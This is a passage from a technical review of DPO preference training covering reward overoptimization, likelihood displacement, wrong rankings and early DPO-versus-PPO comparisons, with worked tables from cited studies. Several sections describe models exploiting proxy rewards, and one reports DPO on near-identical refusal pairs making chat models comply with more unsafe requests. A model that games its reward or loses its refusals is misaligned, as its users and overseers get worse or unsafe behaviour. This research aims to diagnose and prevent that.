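The experiments also tested best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following the formula d(α − βd). Reinforcement learning peaked at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so the same KL divergence can mean quite different amounts of optimisation under two methods.

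### Early signs in DPO

It was unclear whether overoptimization would affect DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. DPO training resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, where the usual risk is overfitting. The Zephyr team had reported that even strong overfitting did not hurt their model's chat scores.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, which first appeared in December 2023, reported a less reassuring result. The figures below are from its March 2024 revision. Its experiments used SFT to train Mistral 7B on either HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, or mathematics, followed by one epoch of preference training on Anthropic's dialogues.

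| Test (% correct) | After SFT | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

Scores on TruthfulQA, which is more similar to the dialogues, rose by 4 to 7 points after DPO. The paper attributes overoptimization to overfitting on the preference data and a KL penalty that fails to keep the model close to the reference model.

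Forgetting seems a better description. In another experiment in the same paper, SFT used the dialogues themselves, and DPO then raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3 to 82.0. So the losses appeared where SFT had just taught a skill that the preference data did not cover. The paper's method, which kept training on the SFT data alongside the preference pairs, avoided most of the damage. The tables also give scores only for the end of training, so it is unclear whether quality had peaked earlier.

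### The experiments of June 2024

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that the original DPO paper had left undone. Rafailov and Finn worked on both papers. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. They trained each of the 63 combinations for one epoch.

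SLiC's hinge loss is zero once β times the gap between a pair's log-ratios reaches 1, so the pair no longer affects training. Unlike IPO's loss, it does not rise again if the gap keeps growing.

GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and each model's win rate was used in place of the gold reward. With so few posts, any single run is weak evidence, so the conclusions rest on the pattern across runs.

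For all three losses, allowing more drift improved the summaries up to a point and then made them worse. The same thing happened within individual runs, where most of the loosely constrained models did best after about a quarter of the epoch and then deteriorated as their KL divergence grew. At the batch size used, that is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

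Model size strongly affected overoptimization, and the 6.9B model was the least prone to it. The 1B model drifted furthest at a given β, began to deteriorate almost immediately, and never wrote summaries as good as the larger models'. This is compatible with the OpenAI result that a larger policy hardly moves the peak, because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model. Enlarging it is like enlarging the policy and the proxy together, and larger proxies did help in the OpenAI experiments.

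IPO overoptimized less than the other two losses, and at 6.9B it showed little or no overoptimization. This agrees with Azar and colleagues' prediction that a finite target would keep the KL penalty effective. Part of IPO's advantage may come from drifting less at the same β. SLiC's loss also stops rewarding wider gaps at a finite point, yet it did about as badly as DPO. A loss may have to narrow the gap when it overshoots, as IPO's does, though the paper does not test this explanation.

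Rafailov and colleagues then fitted OpenAI's reinforcement learning formula to their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, which they found somewhat surprising. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, and it is close to the formula for best-of-n sampling. The data support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't distinguish the reinforcement learning formula from the quadratic in d.

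The paper's plots for Google's Gemma 2 2B, trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogues, show similar trends, so the effect does not depend on Pythia or on Reddit summaries.

### Length, loss and ranking accuracy

Length exploitation does not explain the hump. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with and without Park's length penalty on the 2.8B model, and both versions overoptimized. The penalised model had better length-corrected win rates, but it did worse than ordinary DPO in part of the KL range. They conclude that the penalty changes the trade-off between drift and quality but does not solve overoptimization, and might make it worse.

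They also used a regression on answers the model had written to held-out prompts, to measure how much of an answer's log-ratio its length alone could explain. Length explained much more for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and more for models that had to stay close to the reference. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest feature in the data. As with Park's regressions, part of the relationship arises simply because log-ratios are summed over tokens.

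Neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy, two obvious metrics for choosing among training runs, was a reliable guide to win rate. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer. With DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with win rate. With IPO, there was a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, since larger models both ranked and wrote better. Among models of the same size, it disappeared. A developer who watches only these metrics could train well past the peak in win rate without noticing.

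### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues argue that overoptimization occurs because a finite set of preference pairs does little to constrain the model. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a single prompt has roughly 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token answers, while the dataset has 92,000 pairs across all prompts.

Each preference pair can be written as a list of numbers with one entry for every possible answer: +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the dispreferred one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the policy's log-ratios, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. The loss depends on the policy only through these gaps, so any change to the log-ratios that preserves every gap leaves the loss the same. With far fewer pairs than possible answers, there are infinitely many such changes, and some of them move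 probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

Their example has one prompt and three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The data contain two contradictory pairs, one in which y₁ beats y₂ and one in which y₂ beats y₁, and nothing about y₃. If h is the gap between the log-ratios of y₁ and y₂, the total DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h) - \log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

This is lowest at h = 0, where it equals 2 log 2 (about 1.386). The table lists the loss for three policies when β = 0.1 and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third.

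| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ (never compared) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.3863 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1.3863 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.3875 |

Policies A and B both reach the minimum. If y₃ is gibberish, B is useless, yet its loss is slightly lower than C's, even though C gives a sensible answer nine times out of ten. The paper also lists a more extreme minimum, a policy that always answers y₃. Strictly, this policy is only a limiting case, because the log-ratio of an answer with zero probability is undefined.

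The contradiction only gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. Even without it, multiplying the probabilities of both answers in a pair by the same factor would leave the loss unchanged, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* had already pointed out.

Preference pairs also leave a separate reward model partly undetermined, but classical RLHF then penalises the policy when its own answers drift from the reference model. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so whatever they leave undetermined is also undetermined in the policy.

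This argument proves that bad minima exist. It doesn't show that training reaches them, which depends on the network, the optimiser and the starting point. Nor does it explain why a smaller β makes matters worse. An appendix to the paper offers an explanation for that, based on reading a language model's outputs as estimates of future reward. On this reading, the value V of a half-written answer is an average over all possible next tokens v, where Q(v) is the estimated reward after adding v:

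$$V = \beta\log\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,e^{Q(v)/\beta}$$

When β is large, the value of a half-written answer is close to the average of the estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. When β is small, it is close to the highest estimate for any token, including tokens that never follow this text in the data. Suppose the reference model gives one token a 99% chance and the other 1%, and the true value of both is 0, but the model wrongly estimates the rare one at 1. The half-written answer then gets a value of 0.02 with β = 1 and 0.54 with β = 0.1. One mistaken estimate about a rare token therefore distorts the values of everything before it. The same problem is well known in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. The paper has no experiment that isolates this mechanism in DPO.

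### The tree experiment

To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a tree small enough that they could track every possible answer. Each step offers three choices, like a vocabulary of three tokens. Two steps lead from the root to one of nine leaves, and every leaf then leads to the same end state.

A small recurrent neural network first learned to imitate three example paths, one through each main branch. It then trained on a single preference pair that ranked one of those paths above another. The experiment tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

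With all three losses, the network moved a large share of its probability to a few paths outside the preference pair, and the paths in the pair could lose much of theirs. Changing β made little difference. DPO's results varied a good deal from run to run. In one run at β = 0.1, the preferred path kept a substantial share of the probability, so the team repeated that experiment three more times and again got noisy results. We would expect this variation if many policies have nearly the same loss and training settles on one of them by chance.

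Training on one preference pair is an extreme case, as the paper acknowledges, and a language model trained on thousands of pairs can generalise from one to another. IPO also did badly on the tree, although it had done well at 6.9B parameters. The tree experiment therefore shows that the failure can occur without a language model or a flawed judge, but it's a poor guide to how severe the failure will be in practice.

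### Overfitting or overoptimization?

In 2026, Barla and colleagues described overoptimization as a known problem of DPO that may leave a model worse than it was before training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) disputes the term, arguing that DPO merely overfits its training set, whereas in RLHF the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

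Ordinary overfitting poorly explains the results that Rafailov and colleagues reported in June 2024. Their models trained for one epoch, so no preference pair was repeated, and quality often began to decline after a quarter of the epoch. Overfitting should also raise the loss on held-out data, but Rafailov and colleagues computed their losses on held-out prompts and found no useful relationship between loss and quality.

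*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) followed the original OpenAI design more closely than earlier experiments had. It judged Reddit summaries with a "golden" reward model, trained for two epochs with three random seeds, and fitted the OpenAI curve to the win rates. Its remedy, importance sampling, weights each training example to correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that supplied the data, and caps the weights. In one comparison of caps, the setting with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL divergence. High divergence is evidently not harmful in itself, and its effect depends on which answers gain probability.

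*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes curves that rise and then fall as common among direct alignment algorithms. It reports tests of four values of β on Anthropic's dialogues, in which its method, which adjusts the penalty for each preference pair, had a better peak than DPO.

Overfitting is a more plausible explanation when training lasts several epochs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and set β to 0.01. They used GPT-4 to compare summaries of 512 posts from before and after training. Their method, SquaredPO, in effect raises β for an answer as its probability falls.

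| Win rate over the starting model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

DPO's decline is far larger than the margins of error of about one point, and it resembles what Huang and colleagues had seen with a model an eighth of the size. The comparison is weaker evidence that the remedies work. Even DPO's best result was less than two points above 50%, so there was little to gain from this training, and a method that left the model's summaries unchanged would also have scored 50%.

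### Choosing settings for larger models

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., October 2026) reported the largest test of whether developers can use the loss as a guide. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 258,622 preference pairs. They varied the learning rate and β, saved checkpoints during training, and tested the models on four chat benchmarks and seven fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

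At 4B, the best and worst settings were 295 points apart in Elo, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons, so the best would beat the worst about 84% of the time. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points. If that figure refers to the best setting, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would beat it only about a third of the time.

The loss on held-out pairs did little to prevent such a choice. On a scale from 0 for the best chat setting to 1 for the worst, the settings with the lowest loss averaged 0.62. At 0.6B, the worst setting had the lowest loss. Since DPO's loss depends on β, Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates at the same β, but the correlation between low loss and overall quality still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

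Ranking accuracy tracked overall quality more closely on small models. At 0.6B and 1.7B, the correlation was 0.95 and 1.00 when β was held fixed, which differs from the June 2024 finding for Pythia 1B. At 4B, 8B and 14B, it was −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. The exact values mean little because each comparison covers only a few learning rates, with one training run per setting, but a developer who tested ranking accuracy on a small model would have trusted it too much on a large one.

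These experiments don't plot quality against KL divergence, so they don't directly replicate the hump. They also complicate the advice to use a large β. Every model size did best overall with β at 0.01, the lowest value tested, though models of 4B and above combined it with lower learning rates, which also limit drift. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to UltraFeedback, the three largest models did best with a higher learning rate and β at 0.04, the highest value tested in that comparison. At 8B and 14B, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other.

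The best setting also depends on how quality is measured. At 8B parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was ten times the best one for chat, so training at the rate that gives the best test scores can push a model past its peak in chat.

Testing the model's answers partway through a run is a more reliable way to choose settings than watching the loss. About 30% of the way through training, the ranking of settings by overall quality correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 or higher for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. But no single point in training was always safe for choosing settings. With the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation for chat quality rose from 0.08 after 96 updates to 0.72 after 144.

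## Experiments on the falling probability of preferred answers

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as in the earlier example of policy B. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.30, the dispreferred answer 0.10 and all other answers together 0.60. After some training, these probabilities are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79. The gap between the log-ratios is now 1.90, and at β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.603. The two answers have lost a total of 0.19 in probability, which has gone to answers outside the compared pair.

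*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall during training in both the loss and the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred answers. The loss is the same wherever the lost probability goes, but the paper calls the displacement benign if it goes to answers that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

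### Reports from early 2024

Razin and colleagues list six earlier papers that observed the effect. The first was Pal and colleagues' *Smaug*, in February 2024. Four more followed in April and one in May. Some practitioners had noticed something similar by November 2023, when Lambert told readers that falling implicit rewards were normal.

The early papers disagreed about why the probability of preferred answers falls. Pal and colleagues attributed it to pairs with a small edit distance, where the two answers differ by only a few changes, and reproduced the fall with such pairs in controlled settings. Tajwar and colleagues attributed it to the number of training pairs and to models with too little capacity. Both groups also suspected, without a formal argument, that similarity between the two answers was a more general cause. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) traced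 the fall to the SFT stage before DPO and argued that developers should expect it.

Some of these papers also found that DPO lowered scores in mathematics and reasoning, which Razin and colleagues regard as a case of catastrophic displacement. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so when one of them loses probability, a wrong answer usually gains it. The same loss may do no harm when the prompt is a request for advice, because many other answers are also good.

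### The argument that the fall is expected

Rafailov and colleagues start from an identity. If the answers come from the reference model itself, their average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big]$$

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. The reference model's own answers must therefore lose log-probability on average. Developers often create the reference model by running SFT on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble samples from it, and their average log-probability must fall too.

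*From r to Q* used Pythia 2.8B and the Reddit summaries. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected answers fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the preferred answers' rewards stayed above zero.

The identity forces the probability of preferred answers down only if they are typical of what the reference model writes. Suppose that in the opening example the dispreferred answer falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and all of that probability goes to the preferred answer, which rises to 0.39. The average log-ratio over the reference model's answers is still negative, at −0.15, although the preferred answer has become more likely. Zephyr and Tulu 2 had their SFT stage on other data, and their preferred answers came from other models, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

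In their June 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose and then dipped as preferred answers lost probability. They concluded that this loss of probability is not necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement. The results support the first claim. The second is weaker than it sounds, because under the identity any change to the policy, good or bad, lowers the average. The identity also doesn't determine which answers gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues had warned in April that DPO would shift probability from everything in the data to "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting.

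### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tried to find the missing probability. Their paper, which Ren and Sutherland posted in July 2024, studies how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions on another. For a small step with learning rate η on example x_u, the change in the model's predictions on x_o is approximately

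$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

G is the push that the loss applies to the training example. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. K measures how similarly the model treats the two examples. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, training on a 4 also makes the network more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. SFT only pushes the example answer up, while DPO also pushes the dispreferred answer down.

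The downward push has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call squeezing. A language model gives each token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most, and after the division the less likely ones can lose probability even though their scores rose. The table shows one step of size 1 with a vocabulary of four tokens.

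| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing C up and D down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| B | 15% | 9% | 14% |
| C | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, but A gains nine, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland find that the effect is worst when the token being pushed down was already unlikely. This is common in off-policy DPO.

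They tested the explanation on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the two answers in the pair and many others, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of both. Every kind of answer they tracked became less likely during DPO. Rephrasings of the preferred answer fell in probability faster than the preferred answer itself, while rephrasings of the dispreferred answer fell more slowly than the original, as the similarity term K predicts. Longer SFT beforehand made the probabilities fall further.

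Ren and Sutherland found the gains in the most likely token at each position. They fed the model the preferred answer up to each position, took the log-probability of the token it ranked highest, and added these up. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the preferred answers rose during SFT. The model had become much more confident in its top choices, but this doesn't show which complete answers gained probability, because each top token follows the preferred answer's text, and the top tokens together need not form a sensible answer. They suggest that such peaked predictions could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

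Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and dispreferred answers, so that DPO no longer lowers the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely. They compared the resulting models with models trained in the usual way.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

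Training the model on bad answers made it slightly worse before DPO, but after DPO it was better than the model trained without them. The two judges' estimates of this advantage differed by as much as 14 points.

Squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues prove that in the simplified setting Ren and Sutherland analyse, with one-token answers and a linear model, DPO never makes the preferred answer less likely. The parts of the two pushes that depend on current probabilities cancel in that setting, so in the last column of the four-token table, where C is preferred and D dispreferred, only the scores of C and D change. In longer answers the two pushes act on different texts and need not cancel, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated.

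### Training on a single word

In their main experiments, published in October 2024, Razin and colleagues removed almost every factor that earlier papers had blamed for the fall. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, the researchers trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of tokens. They did this separately for ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

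| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
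| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the displacement was harmless because probability moved to tokens such as lower-case "yes", which still expressed agreement. When they had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning became more likely. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely.

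Displacement occurred even when a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on one prompt with one-token answers, so it doesn't require a large dataset, long answers or a small model. Razin and colleagues got similar results without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO. The result without SFT qualifies the explanation in *From r to Q*, since the SFT stage may contribute to displacement but isn't necessary for it. Training repeatedly on one prompt is an extreme case, though, so the size of these falls in probability is a poor guide to ordinary training.

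Their explanation concerns the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, W, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of W and h. DPO moves h in the direction that separates the two tokens in the pair, W_w − W_l. For any other token z, the log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

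$$\langle W_z,\; W_{w} - W_{l}\rangle + c$$

where c is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the difference, which may be quite unlike the direction of the preferred token.

A toy vocabulary of three words illustrates this. The first coordinate of each word's vector measures how negative the word is, and the second measures how ordinary it is. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which is also the vector for "Yes". The table starts from h = (1, 2) and adds this difference twice, keeping the word vectors fixed.

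| | No (preferred) | Never (dispreferred) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = (1, 2), before training | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| h = (0, 3), after one step | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| h = (−1, 4), after two steps | 12% | 0.1% | 88% |

The gap in log-probability between "No" and "Never" widens at each step, so the DPO loss keeps falling. But "Never" is the more negative word, so moving away from it also moves the model away from negation. In real training the words' vectors change too, which raises the probability of the preferred token, "No". Whether that probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is stronger.

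### A score for similar pairs

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues show that the hidden embeddings of the two answers matter as well. Let s_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and s_l the same sum for the dispreferred answer. Their centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

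A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The exact theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1. The theorem also treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter and describes only the instantaneous rate of change, so the score needed an experimental test.

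The researchers scored the pairs in UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate model on each subset, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with three runs each. The change in the preferred answers' probability followed the order of the scores exactly, from a gain in the lowest-scoring subset to the largest loss in the highest-scoring one. Tests with the AlpacaFarm preference dataset and with IPO gave similar results.

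Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a measure, did not predict the fall in the preferred answers' probability, and neither did the similarity of the two answers' final hidden embeddings. In almost every subset chosen by these measures, the preferred answers became more likely. Since neither measure tracks the fall, those subsets should be fairly ordinary samples of UltraFeedback, which suggests that a minority of pairs caused most of the fall.

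CHES also depends heavily on the answers' lengths. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with 100 preferred and 150 dispreferred tokens would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. With the lengths swapped, it would score −7,500. Real embeddings are not identical, but over 99% of their dot products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so longer dispreferred answers raise the score. Part of CHES's success in the subset test may therefore reflect length instead of similarity. For their next experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version that divides by the answers' lengths.

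### Training models to refuse

That experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it counted as preferred. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one.

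DPO made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. After training, the models complied with some requests to which they had previously written two refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Such a pair might differ only in whether the model apologises, so it contains no information about whether to refuse. But because the two answers are so similar, lowering the probability of one can make the model less likely to refuse in general, much as lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered that of "No".

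The dataset also had pairs of harmful answers with no refusal in them. Training on these favoured one harmful answer over another, so a lower refusal rate is less surprising. Razin and colleagues trained on the two kinds of pair separately, and each kind alone reduced refusals, so the harmful pairs do not explain the result for pairs of refusals. The models had also written all the answers themselves, so on-policy data did not prevent the failure, although Ren and Sutherland's account gave reason to expect that it would help.

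Razin and colleagues then compared two remedies. The first keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second adds an SFT term to the loss that rises when the preferred answer loses probability. Some released models also used this term. Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the problem back. DPO on a separate set of answers with human labels caused no displacement.

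Most of the pairs left after filtering had one refusal and one harmful answer. In this experiment the judge had already labelled every answer, so dropping pairs with two answers of the same kind might have worked nearly as well. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist. Discarding at least 85% of the data is also a serious drawback for a general chat model, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that very similar pairs may still contain useful information. The comparison measured only refusals, so it doesn't show which remedy leaves the model more helpful.

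Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction following and needs no remedy there. They cite Zephyr, Tulu 2, Mixtral and Llama 3 as evidence that DPO works for this purpose.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probability of preferred answers also fell on test data, not only on the training pairs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed that probability moved to answers outside the training distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that handle both images and text, and attributes it to poorly controlled gradients from dispreferred answers to which the model already assigns low probability.

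Researchers have not agreed on the cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) took single gradient steps on 64 prompts. A step on one pair made the preferred answer and others of similar meaning more likely. When the data included many pairs, their gradients interfered, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. The single-pair result seems to conflict with the one-word experiments, but one step on a pair of full answers is a much milder test than a full training run on "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues also accept that extra pairs can make the fall worse.

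*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) revives the argument that the fall is a normal part of learning. It proposes that broad preferences, such as those for following instructions well, spread probability over more answers. Preferred answers are often near the peaks of the reference model's distribution, so they lose probability as the peaks flatten. Squeezing would instead sharpen the peaks. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports sharper peaks in Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic's dialogues, where already unlikely answers also lost the most. Results from one small model aren't enough to decide between the two explanations, and the distribution might flatten for some preferences and sharpen for others.

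Pipano and colleagues connect the fall to the KL penalty. If an answer's probability changes by a factor t, its contribution to the penalty is its reference probability times t log t. This is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the policy matches the reference model. This is normally harmless because the penalty also covers answers that gain probability. But they prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. Under that penalty, the optimal policy cuts every answer in the data, including preferred ones, to at most 37% of its original probability, provided some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high. This condition nearly always holds when there are two answers per prompt.

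Their method, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. They prove that a minimum at t = 1 or above is necessary to avoid displacement but do not prove that it is sufficient. In their experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries, preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers that fell during the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three epochs. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%.

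Reducing displacement did not improve general chat after one epoch. The DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.2% for SquaredPO, and their MT-Bench scores were nearly identical. This somewhat supports the view that moderate displacement is harmless in chat, at least in a model that was already good at it.

Adding an SFT term to the loss remains a common remedy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that preferred answers hardly lost probability with this term, but it did not test the same training without it. The result therefore fits the theory but doesn't measure how much the term helped.

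### Wrong rankings

Displacement is easy to confuse with another failure, in which a model doesn't give the preferred answer a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues reported this failure in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (May 2024). They measured how often models rank the two answers correctly by probability, whereas the ranking accuracy in the overoptimization experiments compares implicit rewards and so measures changes since the reference model. A model can have either failure without the other, even at the same loss.

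| | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, correct ranking | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.603 |
| No displacement, wrong ranking | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.603 |

Zephyr and the 7B Tulu 2 model each ranked 42% of held-out AlpacaFarm pairs correctly. Dividing log-probabilities by answer length raised this to 54% for Zephyr and 53% for Tulu 2. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning, did no better, so the problem is not specific to DPO. Chen and colleagues calculate that Zephyr and Tulu 2 could have reached about 99% at a typical β if they had been trained perfectly on the true proportion of people who prefer each answer.

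They also tracked DPO training on Anthropic's dialogues. In Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model widened the margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings.

This happens because the policy starts from the reference model. If that model gives the dispreferred answer a log-probability c higher than the preferred answer's, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). In the second row of the table, c is 3.7, so the loss would have to fall to 0.526. For long answers, c can be much larger. With c = 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007, and the gradient becomes tiny long before the loss gets that low.

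Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in the Pythia run, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

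## Comparisons with reinforcement learning, and how open recipes changed

A developer could accept all of these failures if DPO still produced models as good as those from reinforcement learning. A simple comparison of DPO and PPO can't settle whether it does, because the methods differ in more than their losses. If PPO does better, the reason could also be that it trains on newly generated answers or uses a separate reward model.

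### DPO against PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. It also tested iterative DPO, in which the latest model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO runs again. The first three rows of the table are for Llama 2 7B and the last two are for Code Llama 34B.

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
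|---|---|---|---|---|
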